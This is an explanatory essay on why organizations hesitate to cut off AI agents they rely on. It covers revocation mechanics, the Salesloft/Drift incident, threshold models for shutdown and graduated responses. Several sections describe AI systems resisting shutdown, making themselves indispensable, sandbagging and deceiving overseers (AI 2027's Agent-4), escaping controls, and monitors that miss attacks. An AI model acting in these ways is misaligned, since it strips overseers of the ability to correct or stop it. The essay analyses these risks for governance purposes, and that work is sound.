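# Why organizations hesitate to cut off AI agents their business depends on

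## What cutting off an AI agent involves

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as paying a supplier, replying to a customer or releasing a new version of a program. An organization that comes to distrust an agent can withdraw its access, often in minutes or less. It may hesitate because the payroll or customer service that runs through the agent would stop too. The problem also exists on a larger scale. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes a US bill of July 2026 that would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, and warns that a shutdown could disrupt organizations around the world.

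An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in the equipment around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, lists external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, which together let the system pursue a goal without continuous human intervention. To use a tool such as a bank's payment portal, the agent needs a credential, which is secret data that the other system accepts as proof of permission. Many agents carry an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request, or an access token, a similar string that an identity service issues, usually for a limited time. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that such keys and tokens generally work for anyone who holds them, and that long-lived ones are often the quickest way to get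 an agent running. Some employees give the agent their own password, in which case blocking the agent also blocks the employee.

A trusted agent is one with standing permission to act without a person approving each action. An agent can stay trusted in this sense long after people begin to doubt it. In the six agencies' example, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. Revocation means withdrawing the credentials and permissions that let an agent act. A fallback is the people, procedures or other systems that can do the agent's work when it is off. Dependence is how much a business process worsens, or whether it stops, when the agent stops, and it is greatest where no fallback exists.

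### Where the time goes

Cutting off an AI agent involves four steps: noticing the trouble, deciding to act, revoking the agent's access and restoring the work. Revocation latency is the time from the first sign of trouble to the moment the agent can no longer act, so it covers only the first three steps. The fourth is included here because whoever decides has to guess how long restoring the work will take.

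Engineers have given the most attention to carrying out the cutoff. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, an administrator selects the agent and clicks "Disable", according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. In software from Okta, another identity vendor, administrators must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorizes it, each by hand. Even then, tokens that the agent already holds keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them. An ordinary Microsoft token lasts 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). A newer mechanism, continuous access evaluation, lets services reject a token before it expires. Microsoft aims for this to happen in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. For software, as opposed to human users, the mechanism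 covers only requests sent to one interface, Microsoft Graph, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*.

Delays in revoking access matter more for an agent than for a person. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that existing systems tolerate these delays because a human user, making about one request a second, completes perhaps 60 unauthorized operations before the revocation takes effect. An agent making a hundred requests a second would complete 6,000 in the same time.

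Stopping an agent also may not stop work it has already started. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case where an operator cancels a task, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a remote worker can still carry out a message already accepted by a queue elsewhere. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing authority only at its source stopped a scheduled action of this kind, but adding a barrier at the receiving system did. The test suite is small and purpose-built, so the results show that the gap exists but not how often it matters. Delegation widens the gap because a revocation must also pass down a chain of agents that have handed permissions to one another, a problem that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes as largely unsolved.

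These delays would be the same for an agent that nobody needed. Whether an organization notices a problem also has little to do with how much it needs the agent, because noticing depends mainly on monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which the monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

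Dependence on an agent mainly affects the deciding and restoring steps. After OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the company adopted a rule that monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they must pause. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. However, the rule governs training runs, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Pausing one delays OpenAI's work and costs it money, but no one's wages depend on it. Companies with agents already at work get different advice. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities may cause running agents to fail, and recommends trying its organization-wide blocks in "report-only" mode first, even for incident response. This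 is a sensible way to avoid a surprise outage, but it leaves the agent working during the trial.

Restoring is well documented in a 2025 case involving Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Salesloft owned Drift, which was connected to its customers' records in Salesforce. Thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records from at least 8 to 18 August, and CyberScoop put the number of potentially affected organizations at over 700. The agent itself was not at fault, since the thieves were using its permissions. According to Foulger's *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (2026), the tokens stopped working on 20 August. On 28 August Salesforce disabled every Salesloft integration, although Salesloft had found no evidence of malicious activity in the integrations other than Drift. The status log in Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) first records reports of disconnections at 3:59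 that afternoon and gives the cause at 6:42. By the next day Salesloft was telling customers how to import their contacts from CSV files, a plain spreadsheet format.

The connection returned on 7 September, ten days after the cut, but each customer had to reconcile its data with Salesloft's staff before synchronization could resume. Salesforce kept Drift itself disabled until further notice (Salesforce, 2025). The decision to cut the connection was probably easier because the company making it did not have to work from CSV files itself.

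### Three cut-offs, hour by hour

The three cases below are invented and use round numbers, but the six agencies describe a closely similar case for each: an agent that approves payments, one that handles support tickets alongside billing and refunds, and one that installs software updates.

A payroll agent calculates wages and sends the payment file to the bank, which accepts files until 5 p.m. on Thursday for wages due on Friday. At 1 p.m. on Thursday, a clerk notices that the agent has changed two employees' account numbers without a request from either. An administrator could disable the agent by 1:05. Having it off does almost no harm before 5 p.m., provided someone else can build the file by then, and staff would have to spend the afternoon finding out whether anyone can. If nobody can, employees go unpaid over the weekend. But if a manager hesitates until 4:50, the agent may already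 have sent the file, and revoking its credentials does not recall a file the bank has accepted. After 5 p.m., switching the agent off again causes little disruption until the next pay run.

When a firm cuts off a customer-service agent, the disruption builds up gradually. Suppose staff see at 9 a.m. that the agent is granting refunds outside the firm's policy, and they cut it off at 9:30. Customers send 400 messages an hour. Ten employees answering eight an hour each can handle 80, so the queue grows by 320 an hour and reaches 2,560 by 5:30 p.m. No single hour is a disaster, so the cut-off is easy to begin, but the pressure to switch the agent back on rises with the queue, whether or not anybody has found out why it was granting the refunds. When the agent returns, it has to clear the backlog as well as answer new messages.

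A deployment agent tests new code and releases it to the live service. At noon engineers find that it has been skipping a required security check, and at 12:10 they revoke its access. On some systems that would not have stopped the agent immediately. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, notes that access to the company's Azure DevOps service could persist for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account, until Microsoft introduced faster revocation. At 1 p.m. the engineers discover that the morning's release exposes customer records. By 2 p.m. they have written a fix, but the release system accepts code only from the agent. They can either build a manual route under pressure or restore the distrusted agent's permissions for one more release. The records stay exposed while they decide, so cutting off the agent has prolonged the incident.

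Organizations hesitate in these cases for four reasons. First, stopping the agent causes losses for the organization and for others, such as employees waiting for their wages. Second, no person, procedure or other system is ready to take over. Third, the people who once did the work have left or forgotten how. Fourth, other systems are hard-coded to work with this particular agent, so even a capable replacement cannot connect to them.

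### Forms of stopping

Operators have several ways to stop an agent, which differ in how much work they interrupt. The mildest is to end a session, the single run in which something went wrong. This suits an isolated fault but does little about an agent that will make the same mistake in its next run. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account.

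Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from acting in other systems but leaves its software intact. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion and the audit records survive. An organization can reactivate a suspended agent, which should make it easier to decide to suspend one.

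Restricting an agent to read-only access lets it view data but not change it. The payroll agent could still draft the payment file for a person to check and send, and the customer-service agent could suggest replies without granting refunds. This preserves much of the work, but it is the wrong measure against an agent that leaks information, because the agent can still read that information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that revoking access can block future reads but cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient.

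An operator can also replace the AI model underneath an agent while keeping the agent's tools, permissions and connections. This helps if the operator suspects the model, but it would not have addressed the stolen Drift tokens. Replacing a model quickly also requires preparation. Gartner advises that a company cannot swap models seamlessly unless it has already placed its own relay between its software and the model's provider. A related product that CrowdStrike released in November 2026 cuts an agent off from its model at such a relay, though EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) notes that the company was still developing controls over the agent's identities and applications.

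The form of full shutdown that TechTarget calls a hard stop simultaneously closes network connections, terminates the running software and revokes the keys of the agent and any associated agents. TechTarget considers this justified for the most serious faults and recommends narrower measures for lesser ones. A graduated response is a planned series of these narrower measures, from slowing an agent to restricting or replacing it.

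### Three views of the hesitation

On one view, once an organization has arranged its work around an AI agent, nobody there will turn the agent off even though the off switch works, and the agent is then for practical purposes outside human control.

Another view is that keeping the agent running can be the right decision. The outage is certain and the suspicion may be mistaken, so it makes sense to ask how probable a danger must be before stopping at once does less harm than waiting. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?*, from a practitioners' site, makes a similar argument that a kill switch fails as a control when the business cannot tolerate the interruption, and that staged containment should replace it.

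The remaining view is that organizations can remove their dependence through engineering. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells customers in *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* that rehearsed manual procedures turn a complete agent failure into "a brief manual period rather than a prolonged outage". If that holds in practice, the payroll manager at 1 p.m. faces no dilemma about cutting off the agent.

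The three views agree on most of the mechanics above but disagree on four questions of fact. The first is how much is lost in an outage and who bears the loss, since the case for keeping a suspect agent running depends on the size of the losses it avoids. The second is whether people can, in practice, take over in the hours available. The third is whether an agent can be separated from the systems that rely on it at a price organizations will pay before anything has gone wrong, which the engineering view also assumes. The fourth is what organizations do once a system they cannot easily spare has proved unfit, which determines whether the off switch is nominal, as some charge.

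## The view that dependence makes the off switch nominal

The fear that people will come to need machines too much to switch them off is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years to keep machines from ruling them. The novel grew partly out of a letter Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, known as *Darwin Among the Machines*, in which he called for the destruction of all machinery. If this was impossible, he argued, "the mischief is already done", and people were not only enslaved but content to be.

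Butler's letter is partly a joke, and its conclusion is too broad for an organization with one suspect agent, because a society that cannot give up all its machines may still be able to give up one. But in the modern argument, as in Butler's, people's refusal to consider switching a machine off is evidence that they have lost control of it.

A century later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, cited Butler approvingly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener rejected the popular belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. He argued that a machine may work so fast that its operators do not know "until too late" when to turn it off. For example, a factory owner who programs the plant for maximum productivity could be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped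 six months earlier.

The difficulty here is noticing the problem, and it would arise even if nobody needed the bottles. Wiener comes closer to dependence when he discusses slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. A clever Greek slave must often have directed a duller Roman master, even though the master kept every legal power.

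### Why AI changes the argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the argument to AI systems trained by trial and error. He worried that training could produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training because that is how it gets deployed. At first it would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally an automated system would fail badly. For example, a law-enforcement system might defend itself when officials tried to decommission it.

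In Christiano's account, people would understand the danger in general terms, but it would be hard to measure and expensive to prevent, so they might wait for a clear warning. If they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could warn them. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and by then reducing its dependence on them "might itself be very expensive". Leaders might find that they had only nominal authority. For example, military commanders might issue an order that the automated institution beneath them ignores.

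In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described two obstacles to taking work back from something like 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying. The lack of an alternative would be a problem even if every system were obedient.

That lack of an alternative is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work that used to require people. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, and a government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive. If AI did the work, people could keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of this leverage. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue,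 which can be less attentive to their citizens.

The owners of AI systems could collectively give up control even if no system planned it and each did what its owner asked. The paper also describes a self-reinforcing cycle that can begin before an agent is installed. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the human skill it requires. The skill becomes scarcer, which makes automation more likely and more necessary.

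Kulveit and colleagues support this view with history and economic reasoning, but they do not measure dependence on AI. They propose measures that others could use, such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. Their argument is also about whole societies, so it does not show how dependent any one firm has become.

### A vote on a suspect system

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from the AI Futures Project, describes in detail a decision about whether to stop a suspect system. OpenBrain, a US company, is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI system that does the company's research at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 also has significant control over daily operations and handles cybersecurity. In August 2027 the company and the government agree to set up a system for the emergency shutdown of any data center where someone detects something suspicious.

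In September, an older system, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, which suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company then applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem.

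The committee could have stopped Agent-4, and two changed votes would have reversed its decision. It is less clear that dependence explains the decision. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4, but they offer this as a reason to stop. The reason to continue is the race with the Chinese company. OpenBrain could also fall back on Agent-3, which is slower and less capable. The scene is therefore a better example of competitive pressure than of an organization that cannot function without its agent.

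*AI 2027* is also fiction, and it has a second ending in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. In a sequel, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain leads two American rivals by only one month, and Agent-4 resists the shutdown. A system in Agent-4's position could resist more easily than most, because OpenBrain's staff would plan and test the shutdown on the network that Agent-4 guards.

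### The argument in steps

Applied to a single organization, the argument has five premises:

1. Giving work to an agent saves money.
2. Much of the saving comes from giving up the people and procedures that could do the work without the agent.
3. Competitors do the same, so an organization that keeps its fallback has higher costs than they do.
4. More work passes to the agent each year, so stopping it costs more each year.
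5. The organization therefore needs ever stronger evidence that the agent is unsafe before it will stop it.

If all five hold for long enough, evidence strong enough to prompt a shutdown is unlikely to arrive in time, so the off switch is nominal.

Switching off an agent becomes more disruptive as a firm cuts the staff who could do its work. The customer-service firm from the previous section receives 400 messages an hour, and with 50 employees it could answer them all without its agent. Suppose it cuts the staff to 40, then 25, then 10, as the agent performs well. Switching the agent off for an eight-hour day would leave 640 unanswered messages after the first cut, 1,600 after the second and 2,560 after the third. The growing backlog gives the firm a reason not to switch the agent off, even for a drill. An agent that is never off then seems reliable enough to take over more of the work,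 which makes the next cut in staff look safe.

The claim that agents save money is the least controversial. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The saving is much smaller when a person has to check every action, but the firm then also keeps somebody who knows the work. The argument about dependence therefore applies mainly to agents trusted to act without that check.

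A firm could spend part of its savings on keeping a few people in practice as a fallback. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, gives a reason to expect that many will not. The short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, while economic reasoning struggles to capture the longer-term value of being able to manage without others. A manager can calculate the salaries saved by dismissing 15 employees but can only guess how much those employees would be worth on the day the agent fails, and in most years keeping them would look like waste. This explains why a fallback might disappear without anyone deciding that it should, but evidence about actual firms is needed to show how often that happens.

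Competition matters most where speed or labor costs decide who wins. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over more control. This is plausible for AI research or software releases, where waiting for people could slow everything down, but less so for payroll. Keeping two clerks who can build a payment file by hand is a small expense for a large employer, and a competitor that saves those salaries is unlikely to drive it out of business.

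A regulator could remove the disadvantage of keeping a fallback by requiring every firm to have one. Kulveit and colleagues support some limits of this kind, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind others. By the same reasoning, a cheap rule should be easier to enforce, so this objection is weaker against a rule about payroll clerks than against a general limit on AI.

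Stopping an agent can become harder even if its workload stays the same. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how organizations may fit their development processes, tools, tests and staff skills to a particular AI model or platform. They then depend on it to produce new software as well as to run the software they already have. However, stopping the agent need not keep getting harder. An agent that already does all of a task cannot take over more of it, and AI that makes software cheaper to write may also make it cheaper to rebuild the connections a replacement needs.

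Accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, rest on a related assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that a bad accident, a new law or a technical stall could interrupt the process, and that some organizations would use the pause to rebuild what they had lost. The objection offers little reassurance about an organization that is already dependent when the interruption comes, since the interruption may itself be the outage it cannot withstand.

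The weakest step in this argument is the claim that organizations need ever stronger evidence to stop an agent as they come to depend on it more. Suppose a payroll agent, if unsafe, would do $10 million of damage before anyone could prove it was unsafe, and stopping it now would cost $1 million. Stopping it is worthwhile once the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 10%. If stopping it would cost $6 million, that threshold rises to 60%, and above $10 million no evidence is enough. But the work that makes an agent expensive to stop usually also lets it do more damage. If the potential damage also rises sixfold, to $60 million, the threshold stays at 10%. The organization therefore needs stronger evidence only if the cost of an outage grows faster than the harm the agent could do.

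As an organization comes to depend on an agent, its own losses from shutting the agent off may well grow faster than its losses from leaving an unsafe agent running. It bears much of the loss from an outage itself, while its customers or employees may bear most of the harm from an unsafe agent. The disruption from a shutdown can also fall on others. In the Salesloft case, Salesforce cut the connection, but the disruption fell mainly on Salesloft's customers. Organizations can also commit before an incident to stopping a system, as OpenAI did with its pause rule for training runs.

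*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats these steps more carefully than most earlier statements of the view. It lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, since people can have the ability to stop a system and still be under pressure to keep it running. It adds that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, which seems right. This makes the argument a prediction about organizations that neglect their fallbacks, and leaves open how many do.

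### Agents that make themselves hard to remove

None of the five premises requires the agent to have aims of its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to the deep integration of many AI systems into society rather than to any single agent or event. Some people who hold the view also claim that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would have a reason to make its own removal expensive.

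*The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes the idea behind this view, which is that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps operating than if somebody switches it off. A capable agent might therefore avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it self-preservation as a goal. It could openly disobey a stop command, but that would alarm people. Becoming indispensable would be less conspicuous. A deployment agent could change the release system so that it accepted code from no one else, or a payroll agent could keep its records in a form that only it could interpret. Either could recommend closing the manual route to save money, and the recommendation might even be correct.

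Agent-4 behaves in roughly this way in *AI 2027*. It stays in its data center rather than trying to escape, because an AI system that appears trustworthy will receive more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. Individual copies do not resist being switched off, which happens routinely during research, but the collective tries to preserve itself. An organization that tested whether single copies would accept shutdown could therefore get a reassuring result from a system that was entrenching itself.

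The support for the claim is mostly theoretical. *The Law of Stop* cites work by Orseau and Armstrong on AI systems that learn from rewards. If people keep interrupting such a system, it may learn to avoid or invite interruptions, and engineers can rule this out for only some learning methods. The article also cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that a designer cannot ensure obedience just by penalizing a system for ignoring a shutdown command, because a large enough reward for finishing the task will outweigh any finite penalty. The stop command has to rank above every other objective, regardless of the reward.

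These results show that skill at a task does not guarantee willingness to be shut down. They do not show a deployed agent making a business dependent on it. Laboratory tests in which a model tampers with its own shutdown would not show that either, because entrenchment would happen over months, through decisions that people approve. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He suggests that because training changes a system gradually, the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

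*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the natural objection to fears about powerful AI is that people could shut down an agent that misbehaved, and that researchers have responded by trying to design agents that behave appropriately when told to stop. Such designs would help with an agent that disobeys, but they don't solve the problem of dependence. An agent could obey every stop command and still act in ways that made people less likely to give one, and no agent design can help an organization that has dismissed everyone who could do the agent's work.

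Outsiders can't easily tell whether dependence was intended. If a release system accepts code only from one agent, the agent may have arranged that, or an engineer may have done it to save time. A log of who proposed each change would help, especially if the agent repeatedly chose the arrangement that was harder to undo when an alternative would have taken no more work. But an agent trained only to finish tasks quickly might leave the same record.

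The remedy depends on whether the dependence was intended. If nobody intended it, the agent can help reduce it by documenting its work, training staff and testing its replacement. If the agent is entrenching itself, its documentation may contain deliberate gaps and its test results may be false, so people or unrelated systems have to do that work. An organization that cannot tell which case it is in would be wise to have somebody else check at least the parts of the work it would need on its first day without the agent.

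### Depending on the work or on the agent

The main reply to this argument is that organizations depend on a function, such as calculating wages, and not on the particular agent that performs it. An employer needs payroll, but it may be able to switch off its current payroll agent if another can take over. On this view, rising dependence on AI does not make the off switch nominal, because an organization can replace the agent it switches off. The safety team in *AI 2027* proposes such a replacement when it asks for Agent-3 back.

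The reply is a good one for a single firm, and it weakens the argument that heavy use of AI leads to loss of control. A company could hand all its customer service to AI and still shut off any one agent at an hour's notice, if it kept a second one connected and tested. The reply does not answer Kulveit and colleagues. They worry that people lose influence when AI in general does the work, and replacing one agent with another does not make people any more necessary.

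Even for a single firm, the reply fails if the replacement has the same fault. Suppose each of two payroll agents has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are unsafe is 0.25%, so the second agent is a valuable fallback. If the only likely cause is a flaw in an AI model that both use, the chance that both are unsafe is still 5%, and good evidence that the first is unsafe is nearly as good a reason to distrust the second. Agents sold under different names may run on the same model, and different models may share training methods or weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned "like all its predecessors", including Agent-3. Going back to Agent-3 would still have reduced the danger, because it was less capable and people understood it better, but it was not trustworthy either.

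The reply also fails if a sound replacement exists but nobody has approved it for the work. A bank may need to review a new agent before letting it send payments, and a military may need to clear one for classified networks. The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 tested how much of an obstacle this is. If approval takes six months, the organization depends on its existing agent for those six months, however many competitors sell the same function.

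## The view that keeping the agent running can be right

Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause an incident, harming people who had nothing to do with the original fault. If someone switches off a payroll agent after it has paid 300 of a firm's 500 employees, 200 people go without wages, and staff may not know which ones. People who think a suspect agent should sometimes be left running accept that it may be dangerous, but they also weigh the harm of stopping it.

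Some AI developers hold a version of this view. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, calls the ability to turn an agent off a critical backstop, but allows that shutting one down may sometimes cause more harm than good, as when a malfunctioning agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. In a more ordinary example, a user stops an agent that has sent only two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. The paper proposes that agents prepare for such interruptions, for instance with a script that warns the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. It adds that these scripts become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complicated, and that cleaning up after some tasks might require another agent.

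O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, make the case in more detail for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They focus on developers of the most advanced models, whose customers build products on them. Shutting down a model can break those products, which in some industries could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when little else relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also discusses this disruption, and calls for research into ways to protect the services that depend on a model when its developer has to shut it down.

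O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown, but they don't explain how to calculate either.

### The evidence threshold

The evidence threshold is the lowest probability of the agent being unsafe at which stopping it immediately would do less harm than waiting. A simple model can illustrate what the threshold depends on, but neither the model nor its figures are an industry standard.

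Let p be the probability that the agent is unsafe, C the outage cost, h the harm it does per hour if it is unsafe, and D the number of hours an inquiry would take. Stopping now costs C. If the organization waits and the agent proves safe, it pays nothing. If the agent proves unsafe, the organization suffers D hours of harm and then has to stop the agent anyway, at a total cost of hD + C. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(hD + C), and stopping now is cheaper when

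p > C / (C + hD)

Suppose a payroll outage would cost $2 million, an unsafe agent would do $50,000 of harm an hour, and an inquiry would take 24 hours. An unsafe agent would do $1.2 million of harm during the inquiry, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 1.2), or 62.5%. If there is a 50% chance that the agent is unsafe, waiting costs $1.6 million on average, compared with $2 million for shutting it down immediately, so the firm does better to leave it running for the day.

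The simpler comparison in the previous section weighed the cost of an outage against the harm alone. It left out the outage that follows if an inquiry confirms the suspicion. When that outage is included, the threshold for shutting the agent down can approach 100% but never reach it. An organization that is certain its agent is unsafe therefore has no reason to wait, unless it can use the time to reduce the cost of the outage.

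The table shows how the threshold moves as the assumptions change. In each row it is the second column divided by the third.

| Assumption | Cost of stopping now | Cost of waiting if the agent is unsafe | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2m | $3.2m | 62.5% |
| The firm already has a fallback | $0.2m | $1.4m | 14% |
| The firm bears only a quarter of the harm | $2m | $2.3m | 87% |
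| The firm builds the fallback while it waits | $2m | $1.4m | None: waiting always costs less |
| The same, plus a 1% chance of an irreversible $500m loss if the agent is unsafe | $2m | $6.4m | 31% |

When a firm should stop an agent depends heavily on whether it has a fallback. A firm with people ready to run payroll should stop the agent when it is 14% likely to be unsafe, while a firm without them should wait until the probability reaches 62.5%. The second firm could therefore be right to keep running an agent that the first would be right to stop, but it is in that position because it failed to arrange a fallback earlier.

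The speed of the harm can matter even more. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. If an outage cost $2 million, an inquiry took one hour and an unsafe agent did harm at Knight Capital's rate, the threshold would be less than 0.5%. The case for waiting is much stronger for an agent that pays wages once a week than for one that trades shares every second.

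The model also rests on the assumption that the inquiry correctly determines whether the agent is safe. In practice, the inquiry may clear an unsafe agent, which then keeps doing harm. Stopping the agent first would not prevent this if the organization relied on the same inquiry to decide whether to switch it back on.

### Preparing before stopping

The fourth row of the table is the best case for waiting. If the firm can use the 24 hours to arrange a fallback that cuts the outage cost to $0.2 million, waiting costs at most $1.4 million, even if the agent is certain to be unsafe, while stopping now costs $2 million. The formula gives a threshold of 2/(0.2 + 1.2), or about 1.43, and since no probability is higher than 1, waiting always costs less.

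The result depends on how quickly the firm can prepare. At $50,000 an hour, the harm reaches $1.8 million after 36 hours, and adding the cost of the cheaper outage brings the total cost of waiting to $2 million. If preparation takes longer than 36 hours, the firm again has to ask how likely the agent is to be unsafe.

The case for waiting also weakens if an unsafe agent has even a small chance of causing a disaster. Suppose it has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible $500 million loss during the wait, perhaps by exposing every customer's bank details. That adds $5 million to the expected cost of waiting with an unsafe agent, and the threshold falls to 31%. If the agent is certainly unsafe, a chance of about one in 800 is enough to make stopping it immediately cheaper than waiting.

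"Prepare first" is therefore sound advice when the preparation is quick and any harm the agent could do in the meantime is limited and mostly reversible. A payroll agent that can't send anything before Thursday's pay run may meet both conditions. An agent that can delete backups or copy customer records probably does not, however expensive it is to replace. The suspect agent should not build the fallback, for the reasons given in the previous section. The first row of the table describes a firm that waits without preparing, so a manager who asks for a day to prepare should be able to say who is building the fallback and when it will be ready.

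### Adding a middle option

The organization can also choose a graduated response. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of measure for developers: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting its permitted uses, and shutting it down. A developer can combine these, for example by filtering out dangerous answers for everyone while limiting the model's autonomy only in high-stakes work.

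The payroll example shows why a middle option is valuable. Suppose the firm lets the agent draft payments but has clerks check each one before it goes out. This costs $100,000 in extra labor over the 24 hours and cuts the harm from an unsafe agent to $10,000 an hour. If p is the probability that the agent is unsafe, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 0.1 + 2.24p, compared with 3.2p for leaving the agent alone and 2 for stopping it. Leaving it alone is cheapest when p is below about 10%, and stopping it is cheapest when p is above about 85%. Between those values, the firm should restrict it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this approach, which lets a firm act on fairly weak evidence without causing an outage.

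The middle option is this good only if the restriction works. Clerks who approve hundreds of payments an hour may stop reading them, and the firm then pays for the checks and still suffers most of the harm. In one fictional scenario in *Deployment corrections*, users get around a model's safety filters and obtain instructions for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model from everyone at once. A graduated response can therefore begin with a full shutdown when milder measures would fail.

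Drug trials follow a different order, with the pause first. O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused COVID-19 trials after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. Any gradual steps came at the restart. After an investigation, an independent safety board could recommend restarting, staying stopped, or starting slowly with more testing, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. Pausing first suits a treatment that few people yet rely on better than it suits a payroll system, though O'Brien and colleagues expect that pausing an AI system will sometimes be far less burdensome than pausing a trial was.

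OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter of 2 September 2026 that it was building "tiered responses for misalignment" for its own models (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). For severe problems, it ultimately wants shutdown to be fully automatic. A person who takes 30 minutes to check an alert is too slow to stop an agent that can do great damage in five minutes.

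### The AI Kill Switch Act

McEachran warned about the side effects of H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. An employer that only uses a payroll agent would have no duties under the bill, but the government might order a developer to shut down the model that the agent runs on. Goryachev points out that a company running agents on somebody else's model controls only its own connection to that model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a sudden order could put such a company's operations at risk unless it keeps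 a second system ready.

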